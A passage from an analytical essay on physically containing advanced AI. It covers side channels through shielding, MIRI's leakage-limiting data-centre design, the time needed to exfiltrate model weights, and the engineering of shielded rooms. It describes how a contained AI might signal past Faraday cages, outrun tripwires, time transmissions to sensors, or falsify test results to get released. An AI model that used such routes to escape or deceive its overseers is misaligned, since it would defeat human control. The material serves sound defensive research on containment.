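Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory, and those signals happened to stay steady for the two milliseconds each measurement lasted. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial and led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a very faint signal could register. When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its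 output voltage rose. Nobody had supplied an aerial or listed the tracks and switches as working parts.

Other circuits depended on nearby equipment. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive mains filtering.

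Sceptics cite the experiment because a blind search, with no understanding of physics, made a radio receiver out of parts that nobody had provided for that purpose, and a superintelligence should do at least as well. *Rich domain* describes the transistors as forming a radio to make a clock. That overstates the result, because the circuits produced an unsteady signal and owed their scores to a loophole in the grading.

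### What the experiment supports

The evolved radio is good evidence that a list of a machine's parts doesn't show everything the machine can do. Anyone who certified that the board had no radio because nobody had fitted one would have been wrong. Someone could make the same mistake about a computer in a shielded room.

But the circuits used ordinary radio, which a shield is built to block. An input with such a high resistance responds mainly to electric fields, and metal blocks those well even at low frequencies. A 60 dB enclosure around the board would probably have left no signal steady enough to amplify. The shield would have worked even if its designer had not suspected that the board could act as a radio, because metal weakens the field whatever produces or receives it.

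The soldering iron is a harder case for the defender because its influence came through the power supply, where the defender relies on a filter instead of a wall. The filtering in this laboratory was not good enough.

The circuits also had advantages that an AI in a sealed room would lack. The program could change how individual transistors were connected, which software on an ordinary computer cannot do. Bird and a co-author later wrote that such behaviour was possible only because many conventional engineering constraints had been relaxed. The circuits received signals from sources in the same laboratory, but none of them sent a message.

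Feedback matters more than any of this. A circuit took less than a millisecond to set up, five to settle and two to measure, so the program could in principle test more than a hundred a second and learn from every score. Without a reply from outside, an AI trying to signal through a wall cannot tell whether anything got out, so it has to work from theory. Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to simulate the discovery of a new kind of sensor, because whoever writes the simulation has to decide in advance which physical effects to include. This limits both a designer using a simulation to predict every leak and an AI using one to plan its escape, though a superintelligence might build a much better model than Layzell did.

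### What an unforeseen channel would need

For an AI to use an overlooked channel, its software has to control some physical effect, the effect has to cross the barrier, and something outside has to pick it out of the noise and act on it. Arbital concedes that this can fail. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon through gravity, which no metal can block, but Arbital's author does not think an AI could use the pull. A 100-gram pebble accelerates the Moon by about 5 × 10⁻²⁹ metres per second squared, which is far too little to carry a message.

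A defender can also narrow down which signals to block without listing every device that might transmit them. Cohen and colleagues try this for their sealed room, where layers of concrete and vacuum surround a human operator. In a later version of their paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), they consider vibrations passing through the support that holds up the operator's glass box. Very low frequencies cannot carry a given amount of information before the episode ends, and very high ones take more energy than the operator can produce. The defenders therefore have to block only the finite band in between, however the operator makes the vibrations.

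Some of their other limits depend on nobody listening. They suggest that a builder could ignore muons, subatomic particles that pass through the walls, on the assumption that nobody will set up muon detectors around the box. They also say there would hardly be time to build a gravitational wave detector before the episode ended. Both points are reasonable for a short session with one operator, but weaker for a computer that runs for years near neighbours the defender does not control.

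These limits also assume that physicists know everything that can carry information. Bloom and Multicore mention that an AI might exploit unknown physics, though they count this among the more speculative ways out. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes a case where experts got physics badly wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. But a hydrogen bomb creates conditions that nobody had been able to study beforehand, while a computer works with ordinary currents at ordinary temperatures, where physicists have tested electromagnetism more thoroughly than almost anything else. A processor could conceivably produce an unknown force that crosses the walls and that existing equipment outside could detect, but the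 evolved radio gives no reason to think this likely.

Otto's commentary on the RAND report argues that an attacker may need little bandwidth. Twenty bits are enough to pick one of about a million messages, but the receiver outside must already know what each message means. An accomplice could agree on the code in advance. Another copy of the same AI might not need to, since two identical systems might settle on the same code without communicating.

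### Defences that people have already beaten

Otto mainly objects that the safeguards RAND recommends have failed against people. Attackers have crossed air gaps, he writes, and human manipulation can get past both Faraday cages and cryptography. He considers it clearly wrong to suggest that safeguards which keep people out might also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI.

The best evidence for this kind of argument comes from software. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws for the main products that isolate one program from another. Researchers had found a critical vulnerability in every product they checked within the previous two years, and were finding new ones fast enough to suggest that many remained. Babcock and colleagues considered these flaws more pressing than speculation about processors that trigger unknown physics, and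 saw no reason to think that any of the products could withstand a superhuman intelligence.

Software is also where a smarter attacker has the clearest advantage, because a large program contains undiscovered mistakes and a better searcher finds more of them. Copper has no comparable set of hidden flaws to search for. When people get a secret out of a shielded room, they usually carry it through the door, leave the door open, or use a cable that somebody allowed in. Those failures show that the room as a whole is weaker than its walls, which is reason enough not to rely on the metal's rated attenuation, but they do not show that an AI could get a signal through the metal.

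An AI can also compromise a test without crossing the air gap. In their earlier paper, Babcock and colleagues point out that disconnecting a computer does not protect the test data or hardware from the AI running on it. A Faraday cage does not protect them either. An AI that never sent a signal could still falsify its results, and its developers might then decide to release it.

Otto accepts that nobody can immediately prove the RAND approach unworkable for every kind of threat, and he thinks one of its stronger proposals is to require several people to act together.

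### Failing once

Engineers usually make things reliable by letting them fail and fixing what broke. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates the trouble with a task that allows only one attempt using the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that controllers lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The investigation's best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve, which nobody could replace in flight, then collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted.

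Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the book regards controlling a superintelligence as harder than the most difficult space mission. NASA could build another probe if one failed, but nobody could correct the design of a superintelligence if it escaped and killed or permanently disempowered everyone. Yudkowsky says in a TED talk that listeners don't need to accept his exact predictions to worry, only to expect that things will not go well on the first really critical try.

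The argument applies less to the shield itself, which engineers can test without an AI in the building. They can put an ordinary transmitter inside, measure what comes out, repair the door and measure again as often as they like. But they cannot test what a superintelligence would do with a route they never thought to measure. Testing can therefore make the shield much more trustworthy than the system as a whole.

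Small risks matter when containment is permanent, because they accumulate. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025), which proposes keeping many superintelligences in separate boxes, acknowledges that this raises the chance of at least one escape. If each of 100 boxes had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The paper leaves the physical design of the boxes, including protection against electromagnetic leaks, to others.

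Defenders who notice a faint transmission within a minute may have time to switch the machine off. According to IEET, Bostrom suggests surrounding the box with detectors that would reveal any attempt at radio communication and lead to a shutdown. He warns that an advanced AI might get round such tripwires in some unexpected way, and that developers might grow impatient with alarms that kept halting their work. The detectors would have a long time to catch a large theft of data over a slow channel, but a short message might be over before anyone had looked at the alarm.

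An extra barrier is worth more if failure would be permanent, as long as it does not persuade its builders to run a system they would otherwise have left switched off, which is Bostrom's worry about false security. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* add that boxing mostly delays the problem, since a less careful developer may build an unboxed AI while the first one is still confined.

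## The case for limiting leakage instead of eliminating it

Supporters and sceptics of containment mostly disagree about whether a barrier would hold. A third approach is to accept that some information will get out and try to limit how fast. The most detailed version is *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It argues that defenders can cheaply hold a data centre's leakage to a few kilobits per second (kb/s), and that this limit is low enough for some purposes.

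MIRI has arms control in mind. If rival governments agreed to run only approved models on their AI chips, each would want evidence that the others were complying. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting network taps on every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre. The taps compute short cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the original data and check that it matches the fingerprints. The scheme fails if the owner can send data around the taps, for example by radio, so the inspecting side has to close or narrow every other route.

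The owner in this scenario is a government that may hide transmitters in its own servers but does not want anyone to find out. Cryptographers call such an opponent a covert adversary. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that builds on the post, Cankaya writes that deterring a covert adversary requires the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught to exceed the expected gain. If that loss would be ten times the gain from cheating, a detection chance of just over 10% is enough. Unlike someone guarding a secret, who loses after one successful break-in, the defender here only has to catch the cheat once, and can keep adding imperfect detection methods to make that more likely.

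### How noise limits a channel

Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, also called the Shannon–Hartley theorem, shows why a low limit is so much easier to reach than zero:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

The bandwidth B is the width, in hertz, of the band of frequencies the sender can use. It limits how quickly the signal can change, allowing about 2B independent pulses per second. The signal-to-noise ratio S/N determines how many pulse heights the receiver can tell apart, roughly √(1 + S/N), because the height of a pulse grows with the square root of its power. The logarithm converts this number into bits, since a choice between two heights carries one bit and a choice among four carries two. Multiplying 2B pulses per second by log₂√(1 + S/N) bits per pulse gives the formula.

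In a band 1 GHz wide, a signal as strong as the noise can carry a billion bits per second. MIRI works out what it would take to hold such a band to 1 kb/s. The capacity then has to be a millionth of the bandwidth, so

S/N = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007

which puts the signal about 62 dB below the noise. From there, each further tenfold cut in the rate takes another 10 dB. A limit of 100 bits per second needs 72 dB and a limit of one bit per second needs 92 dB, while no finite number of decibels brings the rate to zero. A defender who can tolerate 5 kb/s needs only 55 dB.

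Once a signal is this weak, the sender can hardly increase the channel's capacity by using a wider band, because the noise grows in proportion to the bandwidth.

### Getting the signal below the noise

MIRI's example design surrounds eight server racks with thin sheet metal on at least five sides and puts more sheets between the racks. Cables, cooling water and air pass through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. According to MIRI, some high-security enclosures achieve 100 dB of attenuation at radio frequencies from 100 MHz to 10 GHz, but matching this would be complicated for AI racks because they need so much air, power and optical fibre. The design therefore compensates for weaker shielding with jammers, which aim radio noise at the racks. The noise can be far stronger than the racks' normal emissions without harming the electronics. The inspectors generate it unpredictably so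 the owner cannot subtract it from a received signal.

MIRI combines these measures in one formula:

S/N ≤ P × a / J

Here P is the power of the strongest signal that could go undetected, a is the fraction of it that gets through the metal, and J is the power of the jamming. If the jamming is 20 dB stronger than the signal and the metal weakens the signal by another 42 dB, the total is the required 62 dB.

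The effects of shielding and jamming add up for a signal passing from one rack to another, because the metal weakens the signal and a jammer on the far side then drowns out the rest. They do not add up for a receiver outside the enclosure when the jammer is inside. The wall weakens the noise as much as the signal, so jamming alone leaves the signal only 20 dB below the jamming noise. Improving on that requires a wall that weakens the signal to far below the natural noise outside. The listener outside therefore faces whichever defence is stronger, not their sum. A jammer outside the wall would restore the sum but could also disrupt the neighbours' radios.

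Sensors keep P small. An antenna near the racks picks up a hidden signal before the metal has weakened it, but it also picks up the jamming. MIRI suggests two ways around this. Inspectors can switch the jammer off for brief, unpredictable moments and listen. A cheat who tries to stop transmitting when the noise stops will be too late, because the last waves are already on their way to the sensor. This works especially well with sound, which takes about three milliseconds to travel a metre, while a radio wave takes about three nanoseconds. Alternatively, the jammer can run continuously while the sensor subtracts the known noise. Engineers have used subtraction to reduce known noise by 39 dB with ordinary radios. Cankaya still lists the viability of both techniques against different kinds of leak as an open question that needs a hardware demonstration.

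Inspectors also look for hidden transmitters that are silent at the time. If a fraction p of the devices contains one and the inspectors check n devices at random, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Checking 300 devices gives a 95% chance if 1% of devices contain a transmitter, but only 26% if 0.1% do. Both figures assume that inspectors find every transmitter in the devices they check, which may require taking the devices apart. MIRI notes that disassembling or destroying ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars each time. If one rack in a hundred had a hidden transmitter, checking ten would find one less than 10% of the time, though even that chance might deter a government with a great deal to lose.

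Information can leak by routes other than radio, so the design also puts filters on the power cables, though these still pass some low-frequency signals. It breaks solid contact between racks so that vibrations cannot travel between them. The cooling water falls through open air inside a transparent tank, because sound travels well along a continuous column of water. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel.

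MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each unit of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' $32 million cost. The power filters probably account for most of this and for the wide range, because manufacturers now make them mostly by hand and to order. The estimate assumes mass production and leaves out guards and destroyed hardware, which could easily cost more than the parts.

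The post gives no price for sealing the same unit completely, so readers cannot check how much limiting leakage would save. Its argument for a large saving relies on the physics and on the lack of mass-produced high-security rooms and filters. The post is based on a three-week survey. It says governments would probably want to build a prototype and try to defeat it before relying on the design.

### What a slow channel can carry

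MIRI considers kilobits per second useless for the usual ways of training one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange enormous amounts of data. It calls the same rates borderline useless for secretly running a model for outside users, depending on how much use would matter. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a token takes up at most about 17 bits, so 5 kb/s can carry about 300 tokens per second. An eight-rack unit of the kind MIRI describes has 576 chips, and each may produce thousands of tokens per second. Someone secretly running a model could therefore use well under 1% of the unit's capacity, but could still send out a novel's worth of text every six minutes.

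Stealing a model takes much longer. MIRI's example model has 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each, or 560 billion bits in total. The table gives the time to send this model and some smaller items at three rates. The slowest rate, 40 bits per second, comes from a demonstration cited by MIRI in which a computer signalled magnetically through a Faraday cage to a receiver 1.5 metres away.

| What leaves | At 5 kb/s | At 1 kb/s | At 40 b/s |
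|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 0.05 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| One-kilobyte message | 1.6 seconds | 8 seconds | 200 seconds |
| 70 billion weights at 0.1 bit each | 16 days | 81 days | 5.5 years |
| 70 billion weights at 1 bit each | 162 days | 2.2 years | 55 years |
| 70 billion weights at 8 bits each | 3.5 years | 18 years | 444 years |

The two middle rows of weights matter because a thief can compress a model before sending it. Developers usually compress models in ways that keep them fast to run, which limits how small they can get. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, dropped the speed requirement, since a thief can repair the model afterwards. They split the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest match from a shared list of patterns, and repeated the process on the remaining errors.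 After decompression, they trained the model a little more to recover what it had lost.

Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then repaired it with additional training that used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. The repaired model scored 54.9% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. Random weights given the same additional training scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the compressed weights did preserve the model's knowledge. A model of 7 billion weights, compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, fell much further, from 70.5% to 48.5%, though it received much less repair training.

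The figure of 0.1 bit per weight is more speculative. Brown and colleagues found that a 70-billion-weight model could be compressed that far while its weights stayed close to the originals, but they did not test whether the compressed model still worked. If it does, stealing it at 5 kb/s would take about 16 days instead of three and a half years.

A shorter theft is also harder to catch. Brown and colleagues calculate the chance that a theft lasting T days succeeds as (1 − p)^T, where p is the defender's fixed chance of noticing it on any given day. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a theft lasting three and a half years would succeed less than once in 400,000 attempts, but one lasting 16 days would succeed 85% of the time. Brown and colleagues assume a daily chance of only 0.1%, at which the longer theft would succeed about 27% of the time.

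A defender also has to add up the leaks from the whole building. MIRI's limit applies to a single rack or group of racks, and a large data centre may run copies of the same model on many of them. If a hundred units each leaked a different part of the uncompressed model at 5 kb/s, and a receiver could tell the signals apart, the theft would take 13 days instead of three and a half years. With compression to 0.1 bit per weight, it would take about four hours. For the compressed theft to take at least a year, the facility could leak no more than about 220 bits per second in total.

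### When a few bits are enough

At every rate in the table, the key and the short message get out within minutes. Security researchers recognised this problem decades ago. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994), a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes a channel with zero capacity that can still carry any message without error. The first bit takes one unit of time to send, and each bit after that takes twice as long as the one before. The average rate after n bits is n/(2^n − 1), which shrinks towards zero as the message gets longer, but the first four bits take only 15 units. Capacity measures the rate a channel can sustain over a very long time, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a short secret can leak.

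Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a second test, the small message criterion. A defender has to specify how long a leaked message may be, how accurately it may get through and in how much time. For example, a 20-bit message might have to take at least a month to get out. In a 1 GHz band, that would require a signal roughly 143 dB below the noise. This is about 81 dB lower than in MIRI's example, which gives an idea of how much weaker the signal must be to protect short secrets as well as large files.

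In *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, Carrara and Adams (2016) make the same division between systems that are compromised as soon as a small, fixed amount of information leaks and those compromised only if the leak can sustain a high enough rate. A data centre that holds model weights is closer to the second kind, because the weights are so large that stealing them requires a sustained transfer. If it also holds encryption keys, it belongs to the first kind, for which Carrara and Adams recommend measuring how much a sender can leak before someone detects it. In *Air-Gap Covert Channels*, Carrara (2016) notes that the slow channels available to isolated computers are generally fast enough for text and keys.

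How much a few bits can achieve depends on what the receiver already has. In an experiment by Rinberg and colleagues, a small language model attempted a problem, asked a larger model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and then revised its answer. Only the ten one-bit replies have to cross the channel, because the sender can run its own copy of the small model to find out what it will ask. Across tests of mathematics, science and programming, the small model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had first failed but the larger model could solve.

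The small model did nearly as well on many of the tests when it answered its own questions, apparently because checking its work helped. Most of that improvement therefore did not come from the ten bits. On one very difficult exam, the small model corrected 7.9% of its failures with the larger model's help and 6.5% without. The larger model also had access to the correct answers while replying. The experiment supports the idea that two parties with the same model need to exchange less, but the bits from the larger model added only a little knowledge.

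### From a cheating government to a contained AI

An AI trying to escape differs from MIRI's cheating government in several ways, some of which help the defender. Without human accomplices, an AI cannot install an antenna or run a hidden fibre, so it has to signal with the components it already has. Ordinary components can still transmit data quickly. For example, MIRI cites a demonstration in which unmodified memory chips sent 100 kb/s through 15 cm of concrete. An enclosed AI also cannot put receivers wherever it likes, as the government can.

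However, MIRI's limit on the signal's strength holds only if the AI keeps its signal too weak for the sensors to detect. It might instead transmit as strongly as its hardware allows. If that is 20 dB above the sensors' detection threshold, a channel designed for 1 kb/s carries 100 kb/s. If the operators then take ten seconds to cut the power, about 125 kilobytes will leak, enough for a long document or thousands of cryptographic keys.

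Sensors can still protect the weights from such a sender, because stealing that much data takes long enough for operators to notice an alarm and shut the machine down, as with Bostrom's tripwires. But operators have to act on the alarm, and Cankaya warns that false alarms make this difficult even in agreements between governments. A cheat can blame a suspicious reading on a malfunction, and an inspector who treats every malfunction as cheating will soon wreck the agreement. An AI company has a simpler choice because it can switch off its own computers without accusing anyone.

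Detection might also deter some AIs from trying to transmit. An AI that expected a better chance later would have a reason to wait, since it could not be sure how sensitive the sensors were. MIRI recommends keeping the sensors' exact sensitivity secret for this reason. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon would have little to lose by trying.

The largest difference is in how much leakage is acceptable. A treaty inspector can ignore a leaked kilobyte because nobody can train a large model with it, but a containment team may not be able to if it contains a password, instructions for an accomplice or a plan that someone outside can carry out. Cankaya's system faces a similar problem in the rooms where auditors examine the owner's confidential data. Cankaya writes that there is "practically no tolerance" for leaks of the owner's secrets to the inspectors.

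A defender who cannot stop short messages could try to make them less useful. The forum post *Side-channels* accepts the common advice that outward leaks are inevitable, but argues that defenders can keep a program from learning about the outside world. They would give it no clock, network connection or source of randomness, and train it only on data that would look the same in a universe with different chemistry and minds. An AI that knew nothing about people would struggle to write a message that could persuade them. This approach could suit a system built for a narrow task such as proving theorems, but a language model has already learned about people from its training text.

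## Do real enclosures reach their rated attenuation?

A limit on leakage only holds if the shield weakens signals as much as its builders claim. Specialist firms build rooms that provide 100 dB when new. Cheaper rooms can fall short of that by 55 dB or more, and a good room can lose most of its protection through one faulty door seal or one new cable. At radio frequencies, nearly all the energy that escapes goes through joints, doors, vents and wires rather than through the metal itself.

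The largest of these leaks limits the attenuation of the whole enclosure. If a room's walls weaken a signal by 120 dB but its door weakens it by only 40 dB, a receiver outside the door gets a signal 40 dB weaker, and thicker walls would make no difference.

### Slots and seams

Engineers call any gap in the conducting surface an aperture. A radio wave that strikes the inside of a metal wall drives a current along the surface, and the field of this current cancels the wave on the far side. A slot across the current's path forces it to detour around the ends. A voltage then builds up between the edges of the slot, which radiates into the space outside much as a metal rod of the same length would. A common approximation for the attenuation of a single slot is

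attenuation ≈ 20 log₁₀(λ/2L)

where λ is the wavelength and L the length of the slot. A slot half a wavelength long gives no attenuation at all.

| Length of gap | At 100 MHz | At 1 GHz | At 10 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 20 dB | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| 1.5 cm | 40 dB | 20 dB | 0 dB |
| 1.5 mm | 60 dB | 40 dB | 20 dB |

The formula does not include the slot's width, because narrowing a slot does not shorten the detour. A slot 15 cm long and 0.1 mm wide has the same area as a round hole 4.4 mm across. At 1 GHz, a shield with the hole still provides about 31 dB of attenuation, while a shield with the slot provides none. A hairline gap down the side of a door can therefore leak far more than an easily visible hole.

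The approximation assumes a thin wall and a current that runs straight across the slot. Overlapping metal attenuates more than it predicts, since the wave has to travel along the overlap, while a group of similar slots close together attenuates less (by about 20 dB for a hundred of them). By this approximation, a 100 dB rating at 1 GHz allows no open gap longer than about 0.0015 mm, so in practice the builder has to join the metal continuously all the way round.

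### Walls

The most dependable rooms are steel boxes with welded seams. NAVFAC's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026) is a US military guide specification for buildings that must withstand the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. The military also uses it where ordinary TEMPEST shielding would not be enough. By default it calls for steel about 3.4 mm thick and 100 dB of attenuation over most of the frequency range. The steel is thicker than attenuation alone requires because thinner sheet can warp or burn through during welding. Contractors must test the shield for leaks before the interior finishes go in, while they can still reach the seams.

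Bolted rooms are easier to put up and can be taken apart. *RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007), an older US Army Corps of Engineers specification, describes panels of plywood or hardboard with thin steel sheet on both faces. Metal channels clamp the panels together, with screws every 75 or 100 mm. If the panels touched only at the screws, each joint would be a row of slots at least 75 mm long, and the formula gives just 6 dB for a 75 mm slot at 1 GHz. The channels therefore have to press evenly along the whole edge.

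According to USACE, bolted rooms suit a service life of ten years or less and maintain about 50 dB, compared with 100 dB for welded rooms. New bolted rooms can provide much more attenuation. NSA's *National Security Agency Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), usually called NSA 94-106, is the main US specification for rooms that keep signals in, and it permits bolts. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) describes modular rooms that provide 100 dB up to 10 GHz. The two figures for bolted rooms are compatible if 100 dB describes a new room and 50 dB is what its owner can expect to maintain over the years.

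Foil is the weakest of the common options. According to the magazine, builders use it in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), the US government's term for a room where staff handle certain intelligence secrets. Under the construction rules for these rooms, ICD/ICS-705, the foil goes between two layers of plasterboard and extends only 15 to 20 cm onto the floor and ceiling. The rest of the floor and ceiling may have no shielding, and the screws that hold the outer plasterboard pierce the foil. The rules set no attenuation figure and often rely on the distance between the room and the edge of the site. Even so, project documents often require a room with these walls to achieve NSA 94-106 performance.

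### Doors

Opening a door breaks the shield, and closing it has to restore the shield each time. On the hinged doors in NAVFAC's specification, a brass blade along the edge slides between two rows of springy metal fingers, usually made of beryllium copper. Each finger touches the blade separately, which keeps the gaps between contacts short. If dirt or paint keeps 1.5 cm of the fingers from touching the blade, the slot formula gives only 20 dB at 1 GHz for that row. The second row provides some protection, unless the same dirt or knock from a trolley has impaired both.

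Sliding doors can work without contact fingers. In one design, air pressure forces the door against the frame along a strip of bare metal at least 75 mm wide. The builder has to attach a label warning people not to paint the strip, because paint would insulate the door from its frame.

USACE required door designs to survive 100,000 openings in a factory test, with shielding measured before and after. It also wanted each door to provide 10 or 20 dB more shielding than the room as a whole, and to last at least 15 years with proper maintenance. Over 15 years, 100,000 openings average 18 a day. A door that staff opened 50 times a day would reach 100,000 in five and a half years.

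Even a perfect door does not shield while it is open. High-security rooms therefore have two doors with a small lobby between them, and an interlock that stops both from opening at once. The interlock has a manual override for emergencies and unlocks if its power fails. NAVFAC also requires pneumatic seals to release when they lose air pressure. These rules keep people from being trapped, but as a result a power failure or an evacuation could open the shield. A containment team would have to make sure that the computer, including any part running on backup batteries, stops first.

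*SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* (In Compliance Magazine) says that an installer who wants 100 dB of attenuation typically has to take a high-security lock apart and modify it to fit a shielded door, which voids the lock's security rating. No door on the market combined the soundproofing that SCIFs typically need with the attenuation specified in NSA 94-106, so builders who needed both installed two doors.

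### Vents, pipes and optical fibre

Air has to get in and out, which was one of van Eck's reasons for thinking that nobody could completely shield a working terminal. The solution for a room is the waveguide below cutoff, a metal tube too narrow for the waves that it has to block. A square tube of width a can carry a wave only if the frequency is above

f_c = c/2a

where c is the speed of light. Below this cutoff frequency the field dies away exponentially along the tube. For a tube of length l, the attenuation is about

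27 × (l/a) × √(1 − (f/f_c)²) decibels

which is close to 27 dB for each width of length when the frequency f is far below cutoff.

A honeycomb vent is a panel of many such tubes side by side. Cells 5 mm wide have a cutoff of 30 GHz. If they are 25 mm long, each in theory attenuates signals by about 136 dB at low frequencies and about 129 dB at 10 GHz. A real panel provides less attenuation because the leakage from its many cells adds up and the frame has to make good contact with the wall. The vent lets through radio waves above 30 GHz, including those from some short-range radios that operate at 60 GHz.

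The US Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998), better known as MIL-STD-188-125-1, is much less demanding. It requires vents and most pipes to have a cutoff of at least 1.5 GHz and an attenuation of at least 80 dB at 1 GHz. A square tube 10 cm wide and about 40 cm long would meet both conditions. Such a tube is adequate against a nuclear pulse, which has most of its energy at lower frequencies, but a 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi signal would pass through it. For containment, a builder would need narrower tubes than the standard requires.

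A wire running through the tube ruins its shielding. The wire and the tube form a coaxial line, like a television aerial cable. A coaxial line has no cutoff, so it carries waves of every frequency, however narrow the tube is. The Department of Defense therefore bans running conductors through vents.

It also bans plastic and glass linings in pipes, because radio waves are shorter inside these materials and fit into a narrower pipe. Water shortens the waves much more, to about a ninth of their length in air, so filling a pipe with water makes its cutoff frequency about nine times lower. Water also absorbs much of the energy at higher frequencies, but an engineer who checks the pipe empty could still seriously overestimate the shielding.

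A corridor can also act as a waveguide. The Department of Defense recommends this design for the main entrance of a hardened building, with the corridor at least five times as long as the diagonal of its cross-section. A corridor 2.2 metres high has a cutoff of roughly 70 MHz, so it blocks low frequencies even with the doors open, but shielded doors are needed to block higher ones.

Optical fibre suits shielded rooms because glass does not conduct. A fibre can pass through a narrow metal tube without turning the tube into a coaxial line, while a copper data cable needs a filter. The fibre cable must have no metal armour or strengthening wire where it goes through the tube. The US Navy's *Electromagnetic Effects* (NAVSEA, 2005) requires an enclosure to still exceed its specified minimum attenuation after fibre cables or connectors are added. The shielding does not block the light inside the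 fibre, so the fibre can still carry data out of the room.

### Stray wires

An unfiltered wire through the wall leaks more signal than an empty hole of the same size. By the slot formula, a hole 3 mm across provides about 34 dB of attenuation at 1 GHz and 74 dB at 10 MHz. An insulated wire run through that hole picks up signals inside the room, carries them out and radiates them like an antenna, despite the hole's small size. Each power or data cable therefore needs a filter where it crosses the wall.

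*In Compliance Magazine* reports several projects in which the builders filtered the power cables but left some data cables unfiltered because they came in through a concrete floor laid on the ground. An unfiltered cable can carry signals through the shield wherever it enters. The magazine also describes pipes and ducts that cross a shielded room only to serve other parts of the building, and threaded rods that hold up pipes and air conditioning. The rods alone can pierce a shielded ceiling hundreds or even thousands of times, and the plumber who installs them probably does not know how to seal them as a shielding specialist would.

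### Earthing

A closed metal box blocks radio waves just as well without a connection to earth, though many people believe that a Faraday cage depends on one. A signal needs changing fields, and the box blocks these through currents that circulate in its own walls. Earthing does matter for static fields.

An earth wire is a poor connection at radio frequencies. Five metres of wire has an inductance of roughly 5 microhenries, which gives it an impedance of about 300 ohms at 10 MHz. Attaching such a wire to a leaking room does not seal the leak, and the wire may radiate some of the escaping signal.

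Builders still earth shielded rooms, mainly to protect people from electric shocks and to give lightning and the currents from power filters a safe path. NSA 94-106 allows a single earth connection, with a resistance of no more than 1 ohm. When the tester disconnects it, the resistance between the room and the building must be at least 10 million ohms, which shows that no stray pipe or bolt connects the two. The Department of Defense instead allows several earth straps. It requires equipment inside to connect to the inner surface of the shield and equipment outside to the outer surface, so that no earth wire passes through the wall.

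### What a faulty door does to the signal

A link budget shows what these decibels mean for a listener. Suppose someone has left a Wi-Fi card in a computer inside the room. It transmits 100 milliwatts at 2.4 GHz, and a receiver with a simple antenna is one metre away on the other side of the shield. The transmitter's power is 20 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt). The signal loses about 40 dB over that metre just by spreading out.

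The receiver has to distinguish the signal from noise. At room temperature, thermal noise in a 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel is about −101 dBm, and the receiver's electronics typically add around 6 dB. The last row of the table gives the highest data rate that Shannon's formula allows.

| | No shield | 40 dB | 100 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal at the receiver | −20 dBm | −60 dBm | −120 dBm |
| Noise | −95 dBm | −95 dBm | −95 dBm |
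| Signal compared with noise | 75 dB above | 35 dB above | 25 dB below |
| Highest possible rate | 500 Mb/s | 230 Mb/s | 90 kb/s |

A room with a faulty door might provide only 40 dB of attenuation. The signal outside would then be strong enough for an ordinary laptop to receive, and in open air it would stay above the noise out to about 50 metres. At the highest possible rate, a terabyte of model weights would take less than ten hours to leak.

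Behind 100 dB of shielding, an ordinary Wi-Fi receiver would detect nothing. But if the transmission were repeated enough, a purpose-built receiver could in theory still receive up to 90 kilobits per second. At that rate, leaking the terabyte would take nearly three years, but leaking an encryption key would take only a few milliseconds. The radio therefore still needs to be removed, even in a very good room.

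A computer without a radio card is a far weaker source. If software could make its circuits radiate a billionth of a watt, the same receiver could get at most about one bit every 18 minutes through 100 dB of shielding, but about 900 bits per second through 40 dB. A better antenna would raise both rates. The faulty door thus cuts the minimum time needed to leak a 256-bit key from several days to less than a second.

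### How rooms are specified and tested

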